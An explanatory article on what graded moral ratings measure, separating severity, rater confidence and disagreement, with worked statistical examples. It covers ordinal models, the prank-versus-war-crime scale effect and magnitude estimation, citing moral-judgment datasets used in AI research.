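# What a graded moral score means: severity, confidence or disagreement

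## What is a graded moral score, and what might it be measuring?

A graded moral score is a number for how right or wrong something is, on a scale with more than two points. Psychologists usually collect these scores by showing people short descriptions of behaviour and asking them to rate each one from, say, "not wrong" to "extremely wrong". AI researchers now collect such ratings too, and often reuse the psychologists', to build datasets and to compare a model's judgments with people's.

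A moral score near the middle of the scale can come about in several ways, and some of them have little to do with how bad the act is. If a cruel act scores 3.6 and a tactless one 2.8, though, most readers will conclude, often correctly, that people find the cruel act worse.

### What a rater sees

An item is the act, story or image that a rater judges. Many items are a single sentence long. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether language models order moral values consistently. Its items include a professor who marks a student down out of personal dislike and a US ambassador who jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. Members of an online panel had already rated the wrongness of each item on a five-point scale. The professor scored 3.7 and the ambassador 2.8.

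For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset for models that handle both images and text, raters looked at a photograph of a setting and read a line describing an action, such as owning up to a theft and returning the goods. They answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action?" on a five-point scale and marked whether the image, the text or both had helped them decide.

A short row of ordered, labelled answers like this is called a Likert scale, after Rensis Likert, who described the method in 1932. Moral versions have two main forms. A one-pole scale runs upward from no wrongness, so raters cannot use it to praise an act. In *Scents of right and wrong*, an experiment on whether smells affect moral judgment, adults rated acts such as stepping on a kitten's tail as 1 (not wrong), 2 (slightly wrong), 3 (very wrong) or 4 (extremely wrong).

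A two-pole scale runs from bad through neutral to good. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to sort 229 acts in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* They scored grave crimes at −2, ordinary wrongdoing at −1, neutral behaviour at 0, ordinary kindness at +1 and exceptional, often self-sacrificing virtue at +2. The scores are absolute, so a minor offence stays at −1 even if it is the worst act in its batch.

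So the same number can mean different things on different scales. On a wrongness scale from 1 to 5, a 3 means something like "moderately wrong". On a scale from 1 (very immoral) to 5 (very moral), it means that the act is neither, or perhaps a bit of both. Some five-point scales also run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, so a score of 3.7 is just below the top label on a 0 to 4 scale but just below the fourth label on a 1 to 5 scale.

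The wording of the question also matters. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) points out that studies of "moral judgment" have variously asked how bad an act is, whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible and how much blame the person deserves, which may not be the same question. In one experiment Malle describes, participants read a version of the trolley dilemma, in which someone can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. Of those asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% of those asked whether it was wrong should have said yes, but 49% did. The evidence is mixed, however, because other studies found nearly identical ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy".

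Malle suspects that the rating scales may have hidden the difference in those studies, because people often treat wrongness, and especially permissibility, as a yes-or-no matter. English usage fits this suspicion for permissibility. In a billion-word collection of American texts, "bad" appeared 216 times more often in graded phrases (such as "pretty bad") than in all-or-nothing ones. For "permissible" and similar words, the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. Malle argues that people reinterpret a question when it does not suit the case they are judging.

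If a rater thinks that acts are either permissible or not, a 3 on a five-point permissibility scale can hardly mean "moderately permissible". It seems at least as natural to read it as "I'm not sure", although that reading is an inference from Malle's argument and the review did not test it.

### From many answers to one number

Researchers rarely publish a score from one person. They combine several answers, most often by averaging them. The smell experiment averaged each participant's ratings of three harmful acts into one score and their ratings of three "impure" acts into another. Zhang and colleagues had three people check the intensity of every act and used the median answer.

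Some projects go further and reduce graded answers to two categories. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compared language models with human answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll in which people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable various behaviours are. In pilot runs, the models' answers on this scale were noisy, flat or bunched at the ends, so the project reduced both human and model answers to positive or negative. This was a reasonable response to a practical problem, but mild and total disapproval now count the same. The result can therefore measure the share of people on each side, but no longer how strongly anyone condemns the behaviour.

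The alternative is to keep every rater's answer to an item. This full set of answers is the item's label distribution, and anyone can use it later to work out the average, the majority answer or the spread.

### Severity, confidence and disagreement

At least three different quantities can push a graded moral score up, down or towards the middle.

Severity is how bad an act is, given that it is wrong. It is a property of the act, though philosophers argue about whether acts have such a property apart from anyone's opinion of them. The definition only needs severity to be what raters are trying to judge. Someone who picks "not wrong" on a one-pole scale is denying that the act has any severity to rate, rather than reporting a very low severity. A rating on that scale therefore combines two judgments, whether the act is wrong and, if so, how bad it is.

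People can agree on which of two options is better but disagree on how much worse the other is. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), annotators made both judgments for 242 pairs of options. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.977 for which option was better but only 0.335 for how much worse the other was. Only 89 of the pairs were moral ones, and the rest concerned things like etiquette, prudence and plain description, so 0.335 is not a clean estimate of agreement on moral severity.

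Confidence is how sure one rater is of their own judgment, and it can be high or low at any level of severity. A person may be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong but have no idea whether helping a dying relative end their life is gravely wrong or perfectly fine.

Disagreement is how much a group's ratings of the same item vary from person to person. It differs from perceived consensus, which is one rater's guess at how many other people would agree and may be badly wrong.

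Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and disagreement separately in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They took 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether they were at fault. They measured disagreement as each dilemma's controversy, the share of verdicts on the minority side, which runs from 0 (everyone agrees) to 0.5 (an even split). To measure confidence, they had a language model classify how certain each commenter sounded.

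They then asked 2,159 participants for a verdict and a confidence rating, showed most of them some of this information, and asked again. Among participants who saw nothing about other people's views, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person switched verdict or became less sure. This rose to 10.6% among those who saw how certain each side was, and 15.9% among those who saw how the verdicts split. Learning how divided others are evidently affects people differently from learning how sure they are.

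### Three items with the same score

The same score can reflect severity, confidence or disagreement. In an invented example, ten raters use a wrongness scale from 1 (not wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong), where 3 means moderately wrong.

For item A, all ten raters choose 3 because they are sure that the act is moderately wrong. For item B, all ten choose 3 because they cannot tell how wrong the act is. The story may leave out whether the person knew what would happen. For item C, five raters choose 1 and five choose 5, and all are sure.

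| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | ten 3s | ten 3s | five 1s, five 5s |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Are the raters sure? | yes | no | yes |
| What lies behind the 3 | a shared view that the act is moderately wrong | shared doubt | two opposed views |

The mean describes the act as its raters see it only for item A, and for item C it describes a position that nobody holds. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a paper on automated scoring of texts, gives a similar example with two judges on a four-point agreement scale. One disagrees (2) and the other strongly agrees (4), so their average is "agree" (3).

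The spread of the ratings distinguishes item C from the other two. But items A and B each received ten 3s, so any statistic computed from the ratings alone will be the same for both. Telling them apart requires more information, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the raters how sure they are.

Real ratings would be less tidy. Ten people who cannot tell would probably not all choose 3. A few would guess 2 or 4, and item B would start to look like a weak version of item C. The spread would then reflect both doubt and disagreement, which in a way makes the problem worse.

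There is good evidence that people use the middle of a scale to say that they don't know, though it comes from opinion surveys and not from moral ratings. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked the British public in 2008 about the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Whenever someone chose the "neither/nor" midpoint, the interviewer asked why. Depending on the topic, between 53% and 66% said that they didn't really have an opinion, and only 13% to 25% said that their opinion was right in the middle. The rest chose "neither of the above", and most of them also turned out to have no opinion when they explained their answer. Offering an explicit "don't know" in a follow-up survey did not reduce the number of people who used the midpoint this way.

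The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics to find enough people without opinions, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to judgments about cruelty or theft. The type of scale probably matters as well. A person with no opinion can truthfully answer "neither agree nor disagree", and may use the neutral point of a two-pole moral scale the same way. "Moderately wrong" is a more definite answer, so unsure raters may be more reluctant to pick it. Even so, item B clearly matters in practice. *I have to pick a percentage now*, an interview study of how people arrive at moderate survey answers, likewise treats the meaning of those answers as indeterminate.

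### Who uses the scores, and what a misreading costs

Moral psychologists use ratings to choose their materials. To compare the effects of mild, moderate and extreme wrongs, they look for items with low, middling and high averages. If the middling group contains many items like B and C, an apparent response to moderate severity may instead be a response to doubt, or a blend of two opposite reactions. Other researchers then reuse the rated items. Zhang and colleagues took 94 of their 229 acts from one published set of psychology vignettes, and *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) supplied rated photographs that AI researchers have since used to train models.

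A developer who wants an AI system to respond in proportion to how wrong a request is might treat every average of 3 as a moderate wrong. That works for item A. For item B, the system should probably find out more before it reacts, since the raters could not tell what they were looking at. For item C, half the raters will see a moderate response as an insult to someone innocent, and the other half will see it as far too lenient. Collecting more ratings will not fix this, because a thousand more for each item could leave all three averages unchanged.

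A measure of agreement can also be mistaken for a measure of something else. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares human and AI verdicts on 22,451 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, uses the share of commenters who sided with the majority, from 0.5 to 1.0, as a measure of "moral clarity". A dilemma like item C would get the lowest possible clarity even though every rater found it perfectly clear, and one on which nearly everybody hesitantly leaned the same way would score close to 1.0. The label may still fit in many cases.

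All of these complaints are about reading the wrong quantity off a number. The more general reductiveness objection is that a category or number leaves out what matters in a moral judgment, whichever quantity it stands for. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) make a narrower complaint of this kind in *MoralCLIP*, writing that existing methods often reduce morality to a binary and so overlook how many different moral concerns there are.

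## What can the average and the spread of ratings tell us?

Most rating datasets publish a mean and a standard deviation (SD) for each item. The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of raters. The SD is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between each rating and the mean.

The mean of a set of ratings arithmetically limits how large their SD can be. This is one problem with the natural reading of the mean as severity and the SD as disagreement.

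### The ceiling on spread

An act can only average 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 if every rater chooses 5, since no higher answer exists to offset a lower one. Its SD is then 0, whatever the act is. In general, on a scale from a to b, the SD of an item with mean m is at most

√((m − a)(b − m))

The proof uses the product (x − a)(b − x), which is never negative because any rating x lies between a and b. The average of this product over all raters equals (m − a)(b − m) minus the squared SD. That average can't be negative either, so the squared SD can't exceed (m − a)(b − m). The two are equal only if every rater picks one end of the scale or the other.

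| Mean on a 1 to 5 scale | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible SD | 0 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 0 |

Many programs divide by the number of raters minus one when they average the squares, which can push the SD slightly over this ceiling. Five 1s and five 5s then give an SD of 2.11. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) gives the exact maximum for any number of raters. Because raters answer in whole numbers, the SD also has a minimum above zero whenever the mean is not a whole number. If the mean is 2.5, every answer is at least 0.5 away from it, so the SD is at least 0.5.

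Even if people's ratings agree more about grave wrongs than about middling ones, much of that difference may therefore come from the scale. An act with a mean of 4.9 can have an SD of 0.62 at most, while an act with a mean of 3 can have more than three times that. Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, in the paper that the proof supplements, show that this problem can change conclusions. The variability in negative emotion that psychologists regard as a core feature of borderline personality disorder may be due entirely to patients' average level of negative emotion. The same problem occurs in ecology. The number of bird species in Catalonia seemed to peak where the land varied moderately in height. When Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, removed the influence of the mean from the measure of variation, the number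 of species rose steadily with variation instead.

As a remedy, Mestdagh and colleagues propose dividing the SD by its ceiling. The result runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for the most disagreement that the mean allows. Eight 5s and two 4s have an SD of 0.4, while four 2s, two 3s and four 4s have an SD of 0.89. After the division, both come to about 0.45.

This correction works badly near the ends of the scale. Nine 5s and a single 1 get a corrected spread of 1, the maximum, even if someone clicked the 1 by mistake. Mestdagh and colleagues compare their index to a magnifying glass that also enlarges errors, and they advise giving such cases less weight. This is awkward for moral scores because the gravest acts are rated near the end of the scale.

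No correction can help when verdicts are yes/no. If a share p of raters say "wrong", the SD is √(p(1 − p)), so it adds no information to p. The measures of controversy and "moral clarity" that researchers have computed from Reddit verdicts are likewise the vote share in another form.

### Where mid-scale averages come from

The ceiling allows raters to disagree in the middle of a scale but doesn't require them to. We need data to know how often they agree on a middling answer, and the best-known evidence comes from ratings of words rather than moral ratings.

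Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, examined published ratings of 40,000 English words on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), with about 25 raters per word. These are not moral ratings, and the findings may not apply to moral ratings. Pollock plotted the mean and standard deviation (SD) of all 14,592 nouns against every mathematically possible combination of the two. The nouns formed an arch rather than filling the whole range of possible values. Many very concrete words had low SDs, as did some very abstract ones. Near a mean of 3, only a handful had an SD even slightly below 1. Raters tended to choose 1, 2, 4 or 5 rather than 3.

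Many words averaged about 2, which looks fairly abstract, but had SDs well over 1. If every rater had chosen 1, 2 or 3, the SD could not have exceeded about 1. So at least one rater must have scored each of these words above 3, on the concrete side.

Experimenters had been using such words without noticing. Pollock looked up the ratings of the words used in twelve studies that compared concrete with abstract words. In every study, the "abstract" words had an average SD between 1.18 and 1.33. The studies may have been comparing words that people agree are concrete with words whose concreteness people disagree about.

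Pollock says part of the trouble is that a 3 has no clear meaning on this scale. One rater might choose it for something that can be seen and heard but not touched, and another for a word like "deed", which can mean a legal document or a heroic act. A scale of wrongness may well do better, because "moderately wrong" is a much more ordinary idea than "half-touchable".

Pollock's comparison with emotional ratings supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), raters agreed that some words are neutral, but other words looked neutral on average only because some people reacted warmly and others with distaste. "Sushi" averaged 6.25 with an SD of 2.77, and "cell" averaged 4.09 with an SD of 2.69. Pollock finds these high SDs easier to interpret than those for concreteness, because feelings do come in degrees and differ between people. A moral scale with two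 poles has the same kind of neutral midpoint, so its averages would presumably hide disagreement in the same way.

Later work on concreteness has found the arch again. In *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023) compared 500 nouns with means between 2.90 and 3.31 with 500 from each end of the scale. They grouped the individual ratings and found that raters disagreed in systematic patterns. They advise filtering or refining mid-scale words before using them. In *Concreteness ratings for 36,000 Estonian words*, SDs were again highest in the middle. The ratings as a whole did not form two humps. If the humps are missing from the words' averages, this is only weak evidence against the idea that people treat concreteness as either/or, because a word that splits its raters has an average in the middle and helps to fill the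 gap between the humps.

Even together, the mean and the SD can miss differences that only the label distribution shows. For example, if two of twelve raters choose 1, four choose 2, four choose 4 and two choose 5, the mean is 3 and the SD is 1.41. The mean and SD are the same if three choose 1, six choose 3 and three choose 5, even though half the raters now choose the middle answer and nobody did before.

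### Separating items from raters' habits

Another explanation for Pollock's arch doesn't require anyone to be divided. It starts from the fact that Likert answers have an order but no known distances between them. The step from "not wrong" to "slightly wrong" may be larger or smaller than the step from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong". Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. Averages, however, depend on the labels. Ten 3s and an even split between 1s and 5s both average 3 with the usual labels, but 7 and 21 with the new ones.

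A cumulative link mixed model does without the assumption of equal steps. It treats each rating as the visible result of an impression somewhere on a continuous line:

impression = item's position + rater's lean + noise

The item's position is the same for every rater. A rater's lean is the same for every item they rate, and it is positive if they find everything worse than other people do. The noise is what is left over, which researchers often assume follows a bell curve with an SD of 1. Four cut points divide the line into five stretches, one for each answer, and the rater gives the answer for the stretch where their impression falls. The chance of each answer is then the area under the bell curve between two cut points.

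To fit the model, software works backwards from people's ratings to find the cut points, positions and leans that best account for them.

The cut points need not be evenly spaced, and their spacing matters a lot. In the invented example below, the narrow version has cut points at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the answers 2, 3 and 4 each cover a short range, and 1 and 5 cover everything beyond. The even version has cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In both versions, the noise has an SD of 1 and the raters have no lean.

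| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SD of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item at 0, narrow middle | 27% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 27% | 1.58 |
| Item at 0, even cut points | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 1.01 |
| Item at 2, narrow middle | <1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 92% | 0.52 |

In the first row, the impressions have a single peak at the middle answer, but 1 and 5 are the most common ratings. Anyone looking at the counts would suspect that the raters were split into two camps. In the third row, the impressions are just as scattered, but almost all of them fall in the top stretch, so the SD of the ratings is only a third as large.

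Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) made this argument with simulations in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*. They generated impressions for 100 items, with 25 ratings each, and converted the same impressions into ratings using five sets of cut points. The set with wide end stretches produced an arch like Pollock's, and the others produced different shapes. Raw averages distorted the distances between items except where the cut points were evenly spaced, while the model recovered the distances fairly well. Averages preserved the items' order much better than the distances, so a researcher who only wants a ranking loses little by using them.

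The model can estimate a rater's lean because each person rates many items. If someone rates nearly every shared item lower than other people do, that person is probably a lenient rater. The model then places an item that happened to draw several lenient raters somewhat higher than its raw average suggests. In the simulations, this adjustment helped most when raters varied more than items did, and it did no harm otherwise. Rescaling each person's ratings around their own average is simpler and also adjusts for lean, but it still treats the steps on the scale as equal.

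Taylor and colleagues then tried the model on real ratings from 677 people, who had judged on a seven-point scale how similar pairs of letters look. The stretch for an answer of 6 was more than two and a half times as wide as that for a 4. Once the model allowed for this, the arch disappeared, though some pairs still had more scattered impressions than others.

Taylor suggests in *How to (Better) Norm Word Ratings*, a 2024 conference talk, that disagreement in the middle of the scale may not be a problem, and attributes the pattern to treating ordered answers as if they were evenly spaced. Taylor and colleagues also cite Neath and Surprenant's 2020 reply to Pollock. If mid-scale averages meant little, they should be worse at predicting which words people remember, but Neath and Surprenant found that concreteness predicted recall about equally well whether or not raters had agreed on the words.

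These replies show that the arch alone is poor evidence that raters were divided, but they don't show that raters agreed. The standard model assumes that impressions of each item follow a single bell curve, so it can't represent two camps and gives a divided item a wide curve. When Taylor and colleagues simulated impressions with two peaks, the model still estimated the items' positions better than raw averages did, but they didn't test whether it could detect the two peaks.

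Raters do disagree about some items. On a scale of how male or female words seem, "name" and "bridegroom" both average close to neutral, but raters agree about "name" and disagree about "bridegroom". Shared cut points can't explain this difference in spread, because the two words have nearly the same average.

The model's other weakness is that all raters share the same cut points. It lets one rater lean higher than another, but in its usual form it doesn't let one rater avoid the ends of the scale while another uses mostly the ends. Researchers can estimate separate cut points for each rater, but they then have many more quantities to estimate. *VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, did this for ratings of how much harm a false claim could do. The annotators, students and practising vets, had substantially different cut points. The differences looked systematic,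 as if each annotator used the scale in their own consistent way.

The closest data to moral ratings are ratings of hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) analyzes 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, from how respectful a comment is to whether it calls for genocide. It uses a Rasch model, a close relative of the cumulative link model. The model predicts the odds of one answer over the next one down by taking the comment's hatefulness and subtracting the question's difficulty, the rater's threshold and the height of the step between those two answers.

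If a scale works, each step should be higher than the one before. This was not the case for the most serious questions. The genocide question originally had five answers, which had to be merged into two because people's use of the finer steps made no sense. When nine language models answered the same questions, the steps for violence were also out of order, even though the models agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758). So raters can evidently agree on their answers even when the scale isn't working.

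Models of this kind remain uncommon. Syiem and Velloso sampled 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found ten uses of cumulative link models, against 566 significance tests of other kinds. Even a better estimate of an item's position is not a measurement of its severity, because the position reflects whatever influenced the ratings, which may include how strange or disgusting the act is. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which analyses people's ratings of unsafe AI output, treats true severity as not directly observable. It instead examines whether a violation is more likely to be serious when a given rater scores it higher.

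### What a vote share can tell us

The same reasoning applies to yes/no verdicts, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose an act's perceived wrongness is its severity plus noise from a bell curve with an SD of 1, and everyone says "wrong" when perceived wrongness exceeds the same threshold. The share who say "wrong" then depends only on how far the act's severity is above or below the threshold.

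| Severity above the threshold | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who say "wrong" | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

Nobody in this model reports how wrong an act is, but the share who call it wrong rises with severity. That gives some support to the common practice of treating an act that 90% call wrong as worse than one that 70% call wrong. The practice works quite well for mild acts but less well for severe ones, because the share rises 34 points between severity 0 and 1 and only about two points between 2 and 3.

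Those two points are hard to see with realistic numbers of raters. If 25 people judge an act with a severity of 2, the chance that all of them say "wrong" is about 56%. With a severity of 3, it is about 97%. All the raters will often call both acts wrong, and they would often do the same for a far worse act. Adding raters helps a bit, until the few who misread the question outnumber the few who really disagree.

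The shape of the noise also matters most at this end. If the noise follows a logistic curve, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, a severity of 3 gives 99.6% instead of 99.9%. Someone who assumed a bell curve would infer a severity of about 2.6 from that 99.6%.

The amount of noise can also differ between acts. The vote share depends only on severity divided by the SD of the noise. An act with a severity of 2 and a noise SD of 1 gets 98%, and so does an act with a severity of 1 and a noise SD of 0.5, so a ranking by vote share would treat them as equal. The first could be a serious wrong in an ambiguous story and the second a petty theft in a clear one.

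### When two camps have different thresholds

So far we have assumed that all raters share a threshold. Suppose instead that they form two equally large camps, and that the second camp's threshold is 3 units higher. Both camps see an act the same way, but the act must be much worse before the second camp calls it wrong.

| Severity above the first camp's threshold | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
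| First camp says "wrong" | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Second camp says "wrong" | 0.6% | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| Everyone together | 35% | 43% | 57% | 75% |
| Severity inferred by assuming one threshold | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An act that the first camp condemns almost unanimously gets 57% overall. A reader who assumed that everyone used the same threshold would take it for a borderline case. It would also rank below a mild act, with a severity of 0.5, that got 69% because both camps judged it by the first camp's standard.

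The result also depends on the panel's makeup. The act with a severity of 2 gets 81% if the first camp makes up 80% of the panel, but 32% if it makes up 20%. The mixed panel separates the two gravest acts more clearly (57% and 75%) than the first camp alone does, because the second camp's percentages are not yet close to 100%.

A researcher who has verdicts on many acts can partly repair this. A camp that is more lenient by the same amount on every act looks like a camp with a higher threshold, and a model with a term for each rater can adjust for it. But real differences may vary from act to act. Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale built from human answers with one built from language models' answers. The questions about respect and insult had similar spacing on both, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much higher on the models' scale, so no single shift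 would line up the two scales.

Verdicts on only one act can't show whether raters differ in how much wrong they see in it or in their threshold for calling an act wrong. A rater who sees the full wrongness of the act but has a high threshold gives the same "not wrong" verdict as a rater with an ordinary threshold who sees little wrong in it.

### What takes another question

The noise term in these models combines two kinds of variation. A rater might judge the same act differently an hour later, or might have a stable view of that act that differs from their usual tendency. If each person rates each item only once, no analysis can separate the two.

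Suppose that half the raters answer 2 and half answer 4. They may all be torn between the two answers and choose more or less at random. Or half may firmly believe that the act is slightly wrong, and half that it is very wrong. The counts are the same in both cases, so a cumulative link model fitted to them gives the same results. Asking everyone again a month later would help tell these cases apart, provided they had forgotten their first answers. About half of the torn raters would change their answer, but hardly any of the firm ones would.

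For the high threshold, the extra question is about something other than the verdict, such as how much harm the rater thinks the act did. Two raters who both say "not wrong" may answer it very differently.

A rater who uses 3 to mean "I can't tell" can give the same 3 every time the question is repeated, so only a question about confidence will show what the 3 means.

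## Do people rate severity on a stable scale?

The methods described so far for analysing ratings assume that every act has a position on a severity scale. Philosophers disagree about whether wrongness comes in degrees. Even if it does, a rater may give the same act different scores at different times, depending on which other acts come to mind.

### Does wrongness come in degrees?

According to Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, common sense sorts acts into right and wrong but also treats some wrongs as more serious than others. Murder, for example, is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise. Someone who commits a more serious wrong should feel guiltier and, other things equal, deserves more blame and perhaps more punishment. Seriousness may also matter in choices under risk, where a small chance of killing someone could outweigh a near-certainty of breaking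 a promise.

This picture has a threshold with a scale on one side of it, much like a one-pole rating scale that starts at "not wrong".

Scalar views drop the threshold between right and wrong. The best-known version comes from consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Maximising consequentialists count every act except the best available one as wrong, while satisficing consequentialists only require an act to be good enough. Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, argues that consequentialists should draw no such line, because their theories judge an act by how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is a matter of degree. Norcross addresses this argument to people who already find consequentialism attractive, so it gives others little reason to drop the threshold.

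According to McElwee's *Right and Wrong* (2022), the basic verdicts of the resulting theory only rank the actions open to someone by how good their consequences are. Such a ranking covers what one person could have done in one situation, whereas participants in a rating study compare acts by different people in different situations. A scalar consequentialist could score each act by how far it falls short of the best alternative. A billionaire who gives away half a fortune might then score worse than a shoplifter, because the other half could have saved many lives, but few raters would judge the billionaire's act to be worse.

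Other philosophers keep the words "right" and "wrong" but treat them as matters of degree. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, argues that rightness and wrongness lie on a continuous scale. *Degrees and Demands* argues that morality does make demands, but sometimes makes them in degrees. Others disagree. Kagan, in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, finds the arguments against maximising and satisficing unpersuasive, and Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, notes that Ralph Wedgwood considered but rejected the idea that some acts are only slightly wrong.

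Ordinary speakers seem to use "right" and "wrong" as graded words. Three surveys tested this, with 715, 578 and 182 respondents. In the largest, no more than 4% persistently treated the words as all-or-nothing, and the words were about as graded as colour terms. This counts against Malle's suggestion that people often treat wrongness as a yes-or-no matter, but it doesn't address his suggestion about permissibility.

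The philosophical dispute matters most to rating studies at the bottom of the scale. Both sides can accept that murder is worse than breaking a promise, so both can make sense of a number that rates how serious a clear wrong is. They disagree about whether the step from "not wrong" to "slightly wrong" crosses a real boundary or is the same kind of step as the others.

### Evidence for an inner sense of severity

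People may agree that wrongs differ in severity without having anything like a mental scale for it. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tested for such a scale by timing people's decisions. They first established the relative severity of 20 moral violations in a preliminary study. They then showed a second group all 190 possible pairs and asked which violation in each pair was more severe.

The response times had two patterns that psychologists also find when people compare numbers or sizes. One is the distance effect, in which people decide faster when the two things are further apart. Choosing between murder and lying should take less time than choosing between two kinds of theft. The other is the semantic congruity effect, in which people decide faster when the wording of the question fits the pair. For example, they are quicker to pick the larger of two large animals than the smaller, but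 quicker to pick the smaller of two small animals than the larger.

If people only had the categories "wrong" and "not wrong", the difference in severity between two wrong acts should not affect how quickly people compare them. The researchers concluded that people represent severity in much the same way as other continuous magnitudes.

That seems a fair conclusion, but it doesn't establish a unit of severity. People also show a distance effect when they decide which of two letters comes later in the alphabet, although later letters don't have more of anything than earlier ones. The response times are good evidence that people mentally order acts by severity, with some acts closer together than others, but weaker evidence that anyone could say how much worse one act is than another. The experiment also didn't test whether people can give a stable number to an act on its own, because every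 trial was a comparison.

The effect of amount on perceived severity also varies with the kind of wrong. In three studies with 426 participants, reported in *Specks of Dirt and Tons of Pain*, Rottman and Young (2019) found that wrongness ratings rose with the amount of harm an act did but much less with the amount of impurity involved. An experimenter who wants mild, moderate and extreme examples of impurity therefore can't get them just by increasing the amount.

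In *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, Tan, Anderson and Basu ran four experiments with 1,617 participants, who judged two people whose acts were similar but differed in magnitude. The same difference in magnitude changed judgments of moral responsibility more for good acts than for bad ones. If wrongness ratings behave the same way, equal steps on the two sides of a bad-to-good scale may stand for unequal differences between acts.

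### The prank and the war crime

The most striking evidence that ratings shift comes from nine experiments in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026). On ordinary labelled scales, participants seemed to judge a cruel, humiliating prank to be at least as immoral as an internationally recognised war crime involving murder.

Hardly anyone believes this, and the researchers call the result nonsensical. They argue that it arises because phrases like "very immoral" are relative. In a thread announcing the work, Chituc (2025) points out that if a person has a small house and a big dog, the dog is still not larger than the house. People take "big" to mean big for a dog. Similarly, they may take "extremely wrong" to mean extremely wrong for a prank.

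An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a rater uses a scale from 1 to 5, gives a 1 to the mildest act that comes to mind and a 5 to the worst, and spaces everything else evenly between them:

rating = 1 + 4 × (severity − mildest) / (worst − mildest)

Let the prank have a severity of 8 and the war crime a severity of 400.

| Act | Range of acts in mind | Rating |
|---|---|---|
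| Prank, compared with other pranks | 0 to 10 | 4.2 |
| War crime, compared with other war crimes | 100 to 600 | 3.4 |
| Prank, compared with both kinds of act | 0 to 600 | 1.1 |
| War crime, compared with both kinds of act | 0 to 600 | 3.7 |

The rater's view of the two acts stays the same throughout. Only the range changes, and this changes the order of the ratings. The last two rows also match Chituc's report that labelled scales do put the war crime above the prank when the same people see both.

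Many moral psychology experiments give different versions of a story to separate groups so that participants can't guess what the researchers are comparing. But this also lets each group choose its own range. The problem is presumably worst when the stories bring very different kinds of act to mind. If the versions describe the same theft and differ only slightly in the sum stolen, both groups may well choose the same range.

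### Magnitude estimation

When Chituc and colleagues used magnitude estimation, in which people rate something as a multiple of a stated reference, the prank no longer matched or outranked the war crime. S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to study the perceived strength of sensations such as brightness and loudness. According to a Hanover College teaching guide, the experimenter often presents a standard stimulus and gives it a number, such as 20. Participants then rate other stimuli against it, giving 40 to a sound that seems twice as loud and 10 to one that seems half as loud.

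For moral judgment, the standard is an act. Suppose the experimenter says that stealing a bicycle counts as 10, and the rater in the invented example gives this theft a severity of 20 in their own mind. The rater then scores the prank 4 and the war crime 200, whether they see one of the acts or both, because they always compare each act with the bicycle theft. Chituc reports the same pattern in the real experiments, where people rated the war crime as worse whether they judged the acts together or apart.

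Magnitude estimation also has no upper limit, so it doesn't force raters' scores for the gravest acts together. A rater who has given 200 to one atrocity can give 2,000 to another, whereas a five-point scale would put both in the top category.

Because the scale has no upper limit, a single extreme rating can greatly raise the average. If nine raters give an act 20 and the tenth gives it 2,000, the ordinary average is 218. Researchers therefore often use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, giving about 32 here. Many people also find it hard to judge ratios. In research on sensations, this difficulty has led participants to give extreme estimates for the weaker stimuli, which distorts the curve relating physical intensity to perceived strength.

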